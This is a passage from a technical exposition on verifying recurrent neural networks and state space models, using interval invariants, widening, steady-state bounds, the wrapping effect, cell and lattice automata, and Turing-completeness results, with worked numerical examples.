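One way to find an invariant is to start with a box that contains only h_0, apply the box version of the update for all permitted inputs, join the result with the old box, and repeat. If a round leaves the box unchanged, the box is a fixpoint and therefore an invariant. For the network above, the boxes are [0, 0], [−0.762, 0.762], [−0.881, 0.881], [−0.894, 0.894] and so on. The bounds approach ±0.895 but never reach these values in exact arithmetic, so the calculation does not end.

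Patrick Cousot (2024) recalls meeting this problem with program loops in the 1970s. After moderate success with other methods, he and Radhia Cousot thought of pushing unstable bounds to infinity, which they called widening. A program has finitely many variables and each bound can be pushed to infinity only once, so the calculation must end.

In the example both bounds keep moving, so widening gives the interval from −∞ to ∞, a valid but useless invariant. Applying the update to this interval gives [−1, 1], and applying it again gives [−0.905, 0.905]. Both are invariants, because shrinking the input box never enlarges the output box. Recovering precision in this way is called narrowing, which Cousot and Cousot (2014) describe as a later improvement on widening.

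Narrowing works here because tanh turns an infinite bound into a finite one. In the linear network h_t = 0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t, with h_0 = 0 and inputs between 0 and 1, an infinite upper bound stays infinite at every step, even though [0, 2] is an invariant (0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2). Solving for the invariant directly can be better than iterating and widening.

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) proves a related stopping rule for calculations that converge to a single point on a fixed input. Once one computed region contains the next, the earlier region also contains the limit. A recurrent network receives a new input at each step, and its answer may depend on states far from any limit, so its analysis requires an invariant that also covers the initial state.

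### Bounds that grow with time

Some networks have no bounded invariant that contains the initial state. In the network h_t = ReLU(h_(t-1) + x_t), with h_0 = 0 and inputs between −3 and 3, repeated inputs of 3 raise the state by 3 at every step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, therefore let the bounds depend on time. Before step t, the state is at most 3(t − 1). This holds at t = 1, when the state is 0. If it holds at step t, the new state is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound before step t + 1. Over five steps, the state never exceeds 15.

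Their method automates this argument for ReLU networks:

1. Replace every remembered value with an ordinary input and add an input for the time t. The result is a feed-forward network that describes a single step at an unspecified time, and it has only one more neuron than the original.
2. Propose an upper and a lower bound of the form α(t − 1) for each remembered value.
3. Use a verifier for feed-forward networks to check that bounds which hold at time t also hold at time t + 1. If they don't, loosen them.
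4. Use the same verifier to check that no values within the bounds violate the property at any time from 1 to a horizon T_max. If some do, tighten the bounds and repeat.

A binary search finds a suitable α when there is only one remembered value. When there are several, changing one bound can invalidate another. Suppose the new value of m_1 is ReLU(m_1 + m_2 − x), where m_1 is at most 8(t − 1), m_2 is at most 2(t − 1) and x is at least −3. The new value can reach 10t − 7. The bound for m_1 at the next step is 8t, which holds up to t = 3 and fails at t = 4. Jacoby and colleagues use an optimisation solver to choose all the α values at once. The solver needs a constraint for every step, so the user must fix the number of steps in advance.

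They tested the method on six networks that recognise which of 20 people is speaking. The networks had about 220 neurons each, but only two, four or eight remembered values per recurrent layer. They checked each network on 25 inputs, each constant over time, for each horizon from 2 to 20, which gave 2,850 queries. Every input coordinate could change by up to 0.01 at each step. The method proved 1,919 queries (67%) and was inconclusive on the other 931, with a median time of 5.4 seconds. On a smaller network with a horizon of 180, it took 2.5 seconds to answer a query that a tool based on unrolling failed to finish in 24 hours.

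Each query compared only the two speakers with the highest scores, so even when a query is proved, one of the other 18 could still overtake both. The method also proved fewer queries at longer horizons. Jacoby and colleagues explain that their bounds keep growing with t, while the values in the networks typically do not. If the effect of each input on a network gradually fades, the bound needs to level off too.

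### The steady-state radius of one channel

Xie and Alanwar derive such bounds for state space models. In Mamba, each coordinate of the state, which they call a channel, follows the rule

h_t = a_t h_(t-1) + u_t

The decay a_t lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state survives, and u_t is the new contribution. Suppose that at every step a_t can be anything within a_r of a_c, with a largest value a_hi = a_c + a_r below 1, and that u_t can be anything within u_r of u_c. If the old state lies within r of a centre c, the new state differs from a_c c + u_c by

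(a_t − a_c) c + a_t (h_(t-1) − c) + (u_t − u_c)

These three terms are at most a_r |c|, a_hi r and u_r in size. The centre and radius of the interval therefore change as follows:

c′ = a_c c + u_c

r′ = a_hi r + a_r |c| + u_r

Both settle, because a_c and a_hi are below 1. Setting c′ = c and r′ = r gives the steady state:

c* = u_c / (1 − a_c)

r* = (a_r |c*| + u_r) / (1 − a_hi)

For a fixed decay of 0.5 and contributions between 0.9 and 1.1, the centre is 2 and the radius is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the interval is [1.8, 2.2]. If the decay can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, the radius is (0.2 + 0.1)/0.4 = 0.75 and the interval is [1.25, 2.75]. Tracking the endpoints exactly would give [1.5, 2.75], so the formula is slightly loose at the lower end.

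The interval [1.8, 2.2] is an invariant, but it does not contain the initial state 0. A network that starts from 0 only approaches the interval.

### The wrapping effect

A network with several coordinates can mix them at each step, and then boxes may fail completely. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two coordinates, p and q, that start from 0:

p′ = 0.6 p + 0.6 q + 0.5 x

q′ = −0.6 p + 0.6 q + 0.5 x

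Each input x lies between −ε and ε. Without the input, a step rotates the vector (p, q) by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.6 × √2, or about 0.849. The effect of an input therefore shrinks at each later step, and no state is further than about 4.7ε from 0.

Now let each coordinate range over an interval of radius r around 0. The largest possible p′ is 0.6r + 0.6r + 0.5ε, and the same holds for q′, so the new radius is 1.2r + 0.5ε. After t steps, the radius is

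2.5 ε (1.2^t − 1)

At t = 50 this is about 22,700ε, almost five thousand times the limit on the true states. No finite box is an invariant for any ε above 0, because 1.2r + 0.5ε is always greater than r.

The bounds lose precision because each step rotates the square by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. The step also shrinks the square to 0.849 of its size, so the new box is √2 × 0.849, or about 1.2, times as wide as the original square. The next step rotates this whole box, including the corners that no state can reach. Ramon Moore described this wrapping effect in 1966.

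A disk has no corners, so rotation does not enlarge it. In the example, each step multiplies the disk's radius by 0.849 and adds 0.707ε for the new input, so the radius never exceeds 4.7ε.

### Three kinds of recurrence

Whether boxes work over long inputs therefore depends on how the update acts on them. Xie and Alanwar call a type of region exact in time if enclosing the states in the best possible region at every step gives the same result as tracking the true set of states and enclosing it only at the end.

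**Nonnegative diagonal recurrences.** Boxes stay exact over time when each channel only multiplies its own old value by a nonnegative number. Mamba, S4D (an older state space model) with real-valued decays, and minGRU (a simplified GRU whose gates depend only on the input) all meet this condition. Because channels do not mix, the update cannot rotate the box, and some permitted input sequence reaches each end of a channel's interval.

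This holds only once the analysis has computed intervals for a_t and u_t at each step, and those intervals can already be too wide. In minGRU, u_t is (1 − a_t) g_t, where g_t is a candidate value. If g_t is always 1 and a_t varies between 0.4 and 0.6, the state converges to 1. But the box calculation treats a_t and u_t as independent, so its interval tends to [0.67, 1.5].

Xie and Alanwar measured this on small models that classify film reviews, with up to 4,096 words of neutral text before each review. They divided the loss in the bound on the classification margin by the loss that the network's true sensitivity to small changes would explain. This ratio ranged from about 500 to 178,000, so the bounds were very loose. But increasing the added text from 256 to 4,096 words barely loosened them further, as the median ratio changed only by a factor of 0.69 to 1.06, depending on the model.

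**Complex-valued diagonal recurrences.** Other versions of S4D use complex decays, so each step rotates a pair of real coordinates as well as shrinking it. A step that rotates by an angle θ and scales by a factor s multiplies the size of a box by s(|cos θ| + |sin θ|). In two trained models, this factor was at least 1 for 86–87% of the pairs, although every pair shrank. With boxes, the ratio was about 5 × 10^65 on the reviews alone. With disks, the ratios for the same networks were between 5,200 and 6,200, even for infinitely long contexts.

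Disks are not exact over time, but however long the input is, the radius is at most π/2 (about 1.57) times the distance from the centre to the farthest reachable state. This guarantee requires a rotation angle that does not depend on the input; otherwise, no constant limits the loss of precision.

**Gated cells.** In LSTMs and GRUs, the gates and candidate values depend on the previous hidden state, which mixes the coordinates. Xie and Alanwar constructed an LSTM with two hidden units that uses the rotation from the example above. Its gates are constant, with the input and output gates almost fully open and the forget gate almost closed, so it keeps hardly any old memory. Any two of its reachable hidden states are less than 9.4ε apart.

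Near 0, tanh changes its argument very little, so the box again grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step. Further out, tanh flattens and stops the growth. The radius settles where

r = γ tanh(tanh(1.2 r))

with γ = 0.9997 for the open gates. The solution is about 0.47. However small ε is, as long as it is not 0, the limiting box is at least 0.94 wide in each coordinate. With ε = 10⁻⁸, it reaches half that width after 90 steps. Unlike the linear example, this network does have a bounded invariant box, but the box is millions of times wider than the set of true states.

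Trained networks behaved similarly. For the LSTMs that classified whole words, the search found no invariant box for any review. For the GRUs, it found boxes that were too wide to certify anything. Zonotopes and linear bounds remain useful for more steps on gated cells, as the previous section described, but Xie and Alanwar leave open whether any region of fixed size holds for inputs of every length.

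### Certificates for repeated contexts

For stacks of nonnegative diagonal layers, Xie and Alanwar use the steady state to derive a guarantee about long contexts. They consider a document that comes after a passage of P words repeated K times. An attacker may alter each copy differently, but only within a given box around each word.

Reading one whole copy changes the centre and radius in the same way as a single step. The new centre is a constant times the old one plus another constant. The new radius is the product of the P largest decays times the old radius, plus an amount that depends on the centre. The steady state for a whole copy therefore also has a formula, which gives an interval for each position in the passage. These intervals determine the inputs to the next layer. The number of passes over the text does not depend on K.

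The resulting certificate covers the limit as K goes to infinity but no finite K. In the example with decay 0.5 and contributions between 0.9 and 1.1, suppose the passage and the document are each one word long, and the network gives the right label if the final state exceeds 1.45. In the limit, the state is in [1.8, 2.2] before the document and stays there afterwards, so the label is guaranteed to be right. With a single copy of the passage, two contributions of 0.9 give a final state of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.35, and the label is wrong.

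A second certificate covers every K, including 0. Starting from 0, the centre after each copy lies between 0 and c*, and the radius stays below a bound that also has a formula, so one interval can contain the states after any number of copies. In the example, the state before the document lies in [0, 2.2], and the state after it lies in [0.9, 2.2]. A threshold of 0.875 would be safe for every K, but 1.45 is not.

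The wider interval makes certification much harder in practice. On models trained without any robustness objective, with changes of up to 10⁻⁸ in each coordinate of every word vector, the certificate for the limit succeeded on 84–93.5% of reviews, while the certificate for every K succeeded on at most 0.5%. The certificate for every K requires the unaltered network to be right after any number of copies, and channels that forget slowly make the interval between 0 and c* very long.

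### Training for long contexts

Robust training adds a penalty for the worst outcome that the computed bounds allow. Xie and Alanwar applied it to small two-layer models, allowing an attacker to replace words with synonyms. They trained on film reviews of up to 512 words, using box bounds for the reviews alone. In their first study, the average shares of test reviews they could certify over three runs were:

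| Model | Review alone | Infinitely many copies before it | Every number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 47.6% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| minGRU | 52.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| S4D with real decays | 42.5% | 39.8% | 33.2% |

Slow channels explain most of the collapse. In Mamba and minGRU, a channel's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1 − a as the decay a approaches 1. If u_t = (1 − a) g_t, with g_t anywhere between −1 and 1, the radius after n words is 1 − a^n. For a = 0.9999, the radius is 0.05 after 512 words, but it tends to 1 as n grows. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by moving a channel's decay closer to 1, without reducing the effect that a longer context can have. This does not work in the S4D version, because its contributions do not shrink as its decay approaches 1.

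The second study changed the training schedule and tried two remedies. One computed part of the penalty from the certificate for every number of copies. The other capped each channel's time constant, roughly the number of words over which it forgets, at 512.

With both remedies, minGRU reached 83.7% accuracy on unaltered reviews, and the certificate for every number of copies succeeded on 72.2% of them, only 2.8 percentage points below the share certified for the reviews alone. The certificate penalty also worked without the cap.

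The remedies were less successful on Mamba. The new schedule alone preserved 78.5% of its certificates in the limit of infinitely many copies, so the old schedule partly caused the first collapse. With both remedies, 99% of its certificates held for every number of copies, but average accuracy fell by 9.9 points, and two of the three runs ended below the 78% minimum that Xie and Alanwar had set in advance. A penalty computed from the steady state lowered Mamba's accuracy by only 2.2 points and preserved at least 80% of the certificates in the limit, but those certificates don't apply to any finite number of copies.

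The cap makes robustness easier partly by making the models forget. Models with both remedies retained no detectable evidence of a review after reading 4,096 neutral words. In a separate task that required memory, only a cap of 2,048 words, twice the span the models had to remember, both preserved the certificates for every number of copies and kept memory within five points of ordinary robust training. This result held in all three runs of both Mamba and minGRU.

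All these certificates assume exact real arithmetic and a context that repeats one known passage, apart from the permitted substitutions. Xie and Alanwar also tried to cover every context made only of words from a given set, in any order and at any length. Using the models trained with both remedies, they certified 85.5% of reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for minGRU when the set held one neutral word, but none when it held eight words.

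## Joining the two methods in automata labelled with intervals

An analysis can combine the two methods by cutting an invariant into cells, using the cells as the states of an automaton, and computing the transitions with guaranteed bounds instead of samples. The invariant covers inputs of every length, and dividing it into cells lets the analysis follow the order of the symbols, which a single region does not reflect. A learned automaton also follows the order, but without proof that the network behaves the same way.

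### Cells with guaranteed transitions

The construction has three steps:

1. Find an invariant region that contains h_0 and cut it into finitely many cells.
2. Make the cell that contains h_0 the starting state. Let a cell accept if the network accepts at one or more of its vectors.
3. For each cell p and symbol a, compute a region that contains f(h, a) for every h in p, for example a box. Draw a transition on a from p to every cell that this region meets.

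The result is a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several next states for the same state and symbol. It accepts a word if at least one path that reads the word ends in an accepting state.

This automaton accepts every word that the network accepts. Suppose the network accepts the word a_1 … a_t and passes through the hidden states h_0, …, h_t. Each h_i lies in some cell p_i, because the region is invariant. It also lies in the region computed from p_(i-1) and a_i, because h_i = f(h_(i-1), a_i). That region therefore meets p_i, so step 3 added a transition from p_(i-1) to p_i. The path p_0, …, p_t exists, and it ends in an accepting cell because p_t contains h_t.

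If a specification automaton accepts everything that the cell automaton accepts, it also accepts everything that the network accepts. A program can check this condition as it would for an extracted DFA. If the condition holds, this proves that the network meets the specification for words of every length, without random tests. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, state the same inclusion for dynamical systems in general.

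The partition of Weiss and colleagues gives no such proof, because its transitions come from samples. A negative answer from the cell automaton may be a false alarm, so the user still has to run the network on the word that caused it.

### Two networks with one unit

Take two linear networks with a single hidden coordinate. The first follows the rule h_t = 0.4 h_(t-1) + 0.6 when it reads a 1 and h_t = 0.4 h_(t-1) − 0.6 when it reads a 0. The second uses 0.8 in place of 0.4 and 0.2 in place of 0.6. Both start from h_0 = 0.5 and accept when h_t is at least 0. The interval [−1, 1] is an invariant for both, and a cut at 0 gives a lower cell [−1, 0) and an upper cell [0, 1]. The cells lead into these intervals:

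| Network | Cell | Reading a 0 | Reading a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | lower | [−1, −0.6) | [0.2, 0.6) |
| First | upper | [−0.6, −0.2] | [0.6, 1] |
| Second | lower | [−1, −0.2) | [−0.6, 0.2) |
| Second | upper | [−0.2, 0.6] | [0.2, 1] |

For the first network, every interval fits inside one cell. Each word therefore has only one path, which must be the one the network takes. Neither cell contains both accepting and rejecting vectors, so the automaton is a DFA that classifies every word as the network does. It accepts the empty word and all words that end in 1.

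For the second network, two of the intervals contain numbers on both sides of 0, so reading a 0 in the upper cell can lead to either cell, and so can reading a 1 in the lower cell. A path can stay in the upper cell forever, so the automaton accepts every word, including 0000, which the network rejects after passing through 0.2, −0.04, −0.232 and −0.386. The automaton is sound, but it can't rule out any words until the cells are made smaller.

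Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses such false alarms to decide where to split. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test a suspicious path by following it from its first cell and keeping only the states that can take each step. For the path that stays in the upper cell while reading 0000, the remaining states are [0, 0.6] after one symbol, [0, 0.28] after two and [0, 0.024] after three. None remain after the fourth, so no state in the upper cell can take this path.

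The useful places to split follow from the update rule. Reading a 0 leads below 0 exactly when the state is below 0.25, so the first split is at 0.25. The automaton still accepts 0000, because a 0 can lead from the cell [0.25, 1] back into the same cell. The second split is at 0.5625, the state from which a 0 leads to 0.25. The automaton now rejects 0000. A third split, at 0.953125, gives five cells:

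| Cell | Interval | Next cells on 0 | Next cells on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [−1, 0) | A | A, B |
| B | [0, 0.25) | A | B, C |
| C | [0.25, 0.5625) | B | C, D |
| D | [0.5625, 0.953125) | C | D, E |
| E | [0.953125, 1] | D | E |

Each 0 now moves every path down one cell until it reaches A, the only rejecting cell. Four 0s in a row lead to A from any cell, so the network rejects every word that ends in 0000.

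The five-cell automaton still accepts some words that the network rejects, and further splitting will never make it exact, because the second network's language is not regular. For any fixed continuation, the network accepts exactly when its state before the continuation is at or above some threshold. These thresholds are found by running the update rules backwards from 0, which means repeatedly applying y → 1.25y + 0.25 or y → 1.25y − 0.25. One such sequence is 1/4, 1/16, −11/64, 9/256, .... It can continue inside [−1, 1] forever, and its terms are all different because the denominator grows at every step. Words can reach hidden states arbitrarily close to every point in [−1, 1], so some word leads to a state between any two of these thresholds. The prefixes therefore fall into infinitely many Myhill-Nerode classes.

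An automaton can prove a property without being exact, as the example of words ending in 0000 shows. But no splitting strategy can settle every property of every network. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent network accepts at least one word.

### How an abstraction loses its guarantee

Peper and colleagues write about cyber-physical systems, such as software-controlled vehicles, but a recurrent network is mathematically the same kind of object, with an input symbol at each step. They list four typical errors: the cells may fail to cover all the states, the automaton may lack a transition that the system can make, the user may delete inconvenient transitions without proof, or the property checked on the cells may not imply the property intended for the system.

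Sampling causes the second error, and a statistical guarantee repairs it only partly. If N random states produce c_1 transitions that occur exactly once in the sample, then with confidence 1 − δ the missing transitions have a total probability of at most

c_1/N + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ)/N)

Peper and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a vehicle whose states they divide into 1,000 equal cells. With 10,000 samples, 12 transitions seen exactly once and δ = 0.05, the bound is 9.35%. They conclude that the abstraction contains every transition with a probability of at least 10%. But each cell has a probability of 0.1%, so no transition can reach 10% and the conclusion is vacuously true. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take more than 85 million samples, even if no transition occurred exactly once.

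The third error often involves self-loops, which are transitions from a cell to itself. A cell automaton can repeat a self-loop forever even when the real system soon leaves the cell. Peper and colleagues let the user delete the loop after proving that every state in the cell leaves it within a fixed number of steps. This works for checking whether a system eventually reaches a goal, but not for determining which words a network accepts. In the two-cell automaton for the second network, every state in the upper cell leaves it within four 0s, but deleting the loop on 0 would make the automaton reject the word 0, which the network accepts.

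In *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024) built cell automata for trained networks. Each network had 20 ReLU units and had learned to continue the pen movement of a handwritten shape. They divided the space by repeatedly halving cells, making more cells where there were more recorded points, and ended with 28 cells for one shape and 27 for another. They then used the NNV tool to compute, for each cell, a region containing all possible next states.

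These transitions are sound, but two other choices weaken the result. Yang and colleagues divided the range of the sample data into cells and assumed that the network stays inside that range. They also removed self-loops based on recorded movements, using a threshold of 100 recorded points in a cell. A wrongly removed self-loop can make some properties appear true, including the kind they checked, such as that every path from a certain cell enters cell 25 at the next step.

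### Larger trained networks

The main obstacle for larger networks is again the number of cells. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer treat an abstraction as lossy compression, which replaces a precise trajectory with a sequence of cells. They measure accuracy by the average distance between a real trajectory and the furthest trajectory that the abstraction allows from the same starting cell. They prove that for a fixed accuracy and number of steps, the number of cells needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

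This result applies to systems without inputs and concerns the accuracy of whole trajectories. A particular property may need far fewer cells, as in the first network above, where only the sign of h_t matters. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also show that systems which settle at a single point are easier, because a few nested shells around that point can describe the approach to it. However, a network that settled at the same point for all inputs would be useless as a classifier. When a system has inputs, an exact automaton may not exist even if distances between states shrink. The second network above multiplies the distance between two states by 0.8 whenever both receive the same symbol, but no finite automaton is exact for it.

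Some methods reduce the number of coordinates before building a finite abstraction. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes building the abstraction either directly from a system with few dimensions or from a smaller model of a larger system. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) uses the compressed coordinates of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a vector into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. The paper proves that a property which holds on all paths of its finite model also holds for the corresponding trajectories of the original system. Such a theorem has to account for the information lost in compression, because two hidden states with the same compressed form may evolve differently.

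Using the designer's knowledge of the task is another way to avoid a large grid. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) studied ReLU networks trained on a neuroscience experiment in which a subject watches moving dots and then reports whether they moved mostly left or right. The network runs for 110 steps, divided into waiting, watching and responding phases. The update rule is the same throughout, but the inputs differ between phases, so the analysis can look for a separate invariant for each phase.

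The three phases act like a small automaton that the designer already has, with a region of hidden states attached to each phase. Zhang and colleagues track exact polytopes (regions with flat sides) for some steps, then switch to over-approximations and invariants, which they refine when a proof fails. They check properties such as whether the network always answers correctly when every piece of evidence exceeds a threshold, and whether one strong piece of contrary evidence can change the answer. They also train the networks to be easier to verify.

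In *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, Bugaud (2026) certified Elman networks using a single invariant region in which the network always accepts by a positive margin. Finding such a region with boxes took about 14 rounds. A related method, which uses one function to bound the hidden state for every input symbol, verified 109 of 110 networks with up to 70 units, far more units than a grid of cells could handle.

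But Bugaud also proves that certificates of this form exist only for languages whose smallest DFA has an accepting state that no symbol leads out of. The set of words that contain 000 is one such language. Languages that depend on the last few symbols, or on a count modulo some number, have no such certificate. Bugaud's training method succeeded in all 350 runs on languages whose DFA has such a state, and in at most 7% of runs on the others. Ordinary training learned those other languages in 63–100% of runs.

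The first one-unit network shows that this limit comes from using a single region. Its language consists of the empty word and the words ending in 1, so it has no accepting state of the required kind. The upper cell is not invariant because a 0 leads out of it. However, two cells with proved transitions between them certify the network on words of every length. For most regular languages, a proof therefore needs about one region per automaton state, and the remaining problem is to find these regions without a grid.

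Training may help by making the regions well separated. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* reports that networks trained with noise kept 100% accuracy regardless of input length, even on a task that required remembering the first symbol. The 2020 paper takes this as a sign that the clusters of hidden states are stable and that reading them as a DFA may be valid. Proving this would require bounds on where the network sends all the states in each cluster.

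### Transitions that carry boxes

Everything so far has assumed a finite alphabet. When the inputs are real vectors, such as sensor readings, an automaton cannot have a separate transition for each one. Le Gall and Jeannet (2007) encountered this problem in *Analysis of Communicating Infinite State Machines using Lattice Automata*, where they analysed communication protocols whose queued messages can contain arbitrary integers.

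Their solution was the lattice automaton, a finite automaton whose transitions carry sets of values instead of single symbols. The sets come from a lattice, an ordered collection in which any two elements have a smallest element above both. Boxes form a lattice, in which the smallest element above two boxes is their join. If one transition carries [0, 1] and the next carries [1, 2], the automaton accepts the sequence 0.3, 1.7 because each number lies in the corresponding interval.

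Without further restrictions, two states could have any number of transitions between them, each labelled with a different small interval. Le Gall and Jeannet therefore divide the possible inputs into finitely many classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. They require each transition's interval to stay within one class, and they join transitions between the same states if their intervals are in the same class. Joining [0, 1] and [3, 4] gives [0, 4], which also includes the numbers between 1 and 3. A finer division adds fewer unwanted values but allows more transitions.

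Replacing every label with the name of its class gives an ordinary finite automaton, which Le Gall and Jeannet call the shape. They use the shape to extend standard operations, such as making an automaton deterministic, to lattice automata. They also give a test for whether one lattice automaton accepts everything another does, so a specification can itself contain intervals.

In their protocol analysis, the automaton over-approximates all the messages a queue can hold. The analysis computes the effect of every send and receive operation, and uses widening to stop after finitely many rounds. For a protocol that allows ten unacknowledged messages, the analysis proved that the next message number never exceeds the last acknowledged number by more than ten. The automaton's soundness comes from this calculation, so a lattice automaton built in another way is not automatically sound.

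### Learning the boxes from recorded runs

Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use lattice automata with boxes as surrogates for Elman networks. Their algorithm is passive, which means that it works from a fixed set of recorded runs and asks the network no further questions. Each run lists the inputs, the hidden states and the yes/no answers at every step. The algorithm adapts the state merging of Merrill and Tsilivis to real-valued inputs:

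1. Divide the possible inputs into finitely many classes.
2. Build a prefix tree from the runs. Two runs share a branch as long as their inputs belong to the same classes. Each transition carries the smallest box around its recorded inputs, and each state carries the smallest box around its recorded hidden states.
3. Merge two states if they give the same answer and the centres of their hidden-state boxes have a high enough cosine similarity.
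4. Join the boxes of merged states and of any transitions that now connect the same states and belong to the same class. Repeat until no pair is similar enough.

Suppose the classes are negative and non-negative numbers, and one run begins with 1.4, −1.07 and another with 3.39, −3.2. Both runs take the same two transitions, labelled [1.4, 3.39] and [−3.2, −1.07]. If the network accepted both beginnings, the automaton also accepts the sequence 2, −2, which neither run contained.

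The second step includes a check on whether the classes are fine enough. If two runs pass through the same sequence of classes but the network gives different answers, the classes are too coarse and the user has to try a finer division. The check can only find conflicts among the recorded runs.

Slimi and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Tomita languages and on a real-valued version they call Tomita 2.0. There, numbers from −10 up to but not including 0 replace one symbol, and numbers from 0 to 10 replace the other. Language 1, for example, consists of all sequences of numbers between 0 and 10, and language 4 forbids three negative numbers in a row. Building an automaton took a few seconds.

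On both benchmarks, the automata for languages 1 to 7 had 1, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4 states. These are the sizes of the smallest DFAs, not counting the rejecting state that no continuation can leave. A lattice automaton can omit that state by leaving out the transitions into it. Fidelity was 100% for all 14 networks. Slimi and colleagues corrected errors in their merging and minimisation code and in the training of the networks, and these figures replace those in an earlier workshop version.

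An automaton with 100% fidelity may still disagree with the network on some words, as the result for Tomita language 6 shows. The network's accuracy was 99.89%, so it misclassified some words. The three-state automaton that agreed with it on every test word is almost certainly the correct one for the language, so it would disagree with the network on exactly the misclassified words. The words used to measure fidelity probably included none of these.

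Tomita 2.0 is also an easy test of real-valued inputs. Within the permitted range, only the sign of each number matters, so dividing the inputs at 0 turns every language back into its original two-symbol version. This explains why the automata had the same sizes on both benchmarks. For a network that takes word vectors as input, nobody knows in advance where to divide them. Slimi and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and name time series forecasting as a future application.

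### Errors in both directions

The algorithm guarantees that the automaton accepts every recorded word that the network accepted, and that each state's box contains the hidden states recorded there. Merging preserves this because it keeps all existing paths. The automaton therefore over-approximates the accepted runs in the sample, but Slimi and colleagues acknowledge that it may accept words that the network rejects. It may also reject words that the network accepts if the sample is too small. The earlier *DeepCruiser* (2018) has a similar limit because its abstract model over-approximates only the observed runs.

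Both errors occur with the one-unit networks above. When the second network is recorded on 0000, with 0 and 1 as separate input classes, the algorithm merges the states 0.5 and 0.2, because both accept and the cosine similarity of two positive numbers is always 1. The merged state has a loop on 0, so the automaton accepts 0000, although the network rejected it in the recording. Cosine similarity can distinguish more hidden states when they have many coordinates, but it still ignores the lengths of the vectors.

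The opposite error occurs if we record the first network only on 00 and 11. After merging, the automaton has one accepting and one rejecting state, but no recorded run reads a 1 in the rejecting state. The automaton therefore rejects 01, which the network accepts with a final state of 0.44. The sound construction includes the missing transition because it computes where each input takes the whole lower cell.

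Boxes around recorded inputs can also be too small. If a transition's box is built from 999 numbers drawn uniformly from an interval, the next number drawn falls outside the box with probability 2/1,000. For a word of 100 such numbers, the probability that at least one falls outside is about 18%, and the automaton may then reject a word that the network accepts. Inputs with more coordinates make this more likely, because each coordinate has its own range.

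The boxes attached to the states can be used to check a learned automaton against the network. For each state and input class, an interval calculation can bound the vectors that the network reaches from the state's box on any input in the class. If the boxes of the next states always cover this bounded region, the starting box contains h_0, and every state whose box contains an accepting vector is an accepting state, then the proof at the start of this section applies. The boxes may overlap and need not form a grid. Slimi and colleagues do not include such a check.

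For the automaton learned from 00 and 11, the check fails at first because reading a 0 from −0.76, in the rejecting state's box [−0.76, −0.4], leads to −0.904, which is outside the box. Enlarging the boxes to [−1, −0.2] and [0.2, 1] and adding the missing transition fix this. From the upper box, a 0 leads into [−0.52, −0.2] and a 1 into [0.68, 1]. From the lower box, a 0 leads into [−1, −0.68] and a 1 into [0.2, 0.52]. The corrected automaton is exact for words of every length.

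## Properties that no algorithm can decide

Cell splitting can continue forever, and analyses with boxes raise false alarms. Better algorithms can make both problems rarer, but none can remove them for all recurrent networks. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s that a recurrent network with exact rational arithmetic can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has finitely many control states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever halts.

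To prove that a property of networks is undecidable, one can reduce the halting problem to it. The reduction turns any given machine into a network that has the property exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decided the property for all networks would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

### A stack in the digits of one number

A network has to store a tape of unbounded length in a fixed number of hidden coordinates. Siegelmann and Sontag therefore represented the tape as two stacks, which are lists that a machine changes only at the top. One stack holds the tape to the left of the head, and the other holds the rest. To move the head by one cell, the machine moves the top symbol of one stack to the top of the other.

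Each stack fits into one hidden coordinate, as the digits of a fraction. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, explain why binary digits do not work. A stack with a 0 on top and many 1s below it is a number just under 1/2, while a stack that holds a single 1 is exactly 1/2. To read the top bit, the network would have to jump from 0 to 1 between numbers that can be arbitrarily close, and a continuous function cannot do this. Siegelmann and Sontag used base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. A stack with the bits u_1, u_2, … from the top down is then the number

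s = (2u_1 + 1)/4 + (2u_2 + 1)/4² + …

A stack with a 0 on top lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and a stack with a 1 on top lies between 0.75 and 1. The gap between these ranges makes the top bit readable. If clip(v) raises values below 0 to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1, the stack operations are:

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Read the top bit u_1 | clip(4s − 2) |
| Push a bit u | s/4 + (2u + 1)/4 |
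| Pop the top bit | 4s − (2u_1 + 1) |

For example, a stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is encoded as 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Reading the top bit gives clip(1.25) = 1, and popping it gives 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, which encodes a stack holding a single 0.

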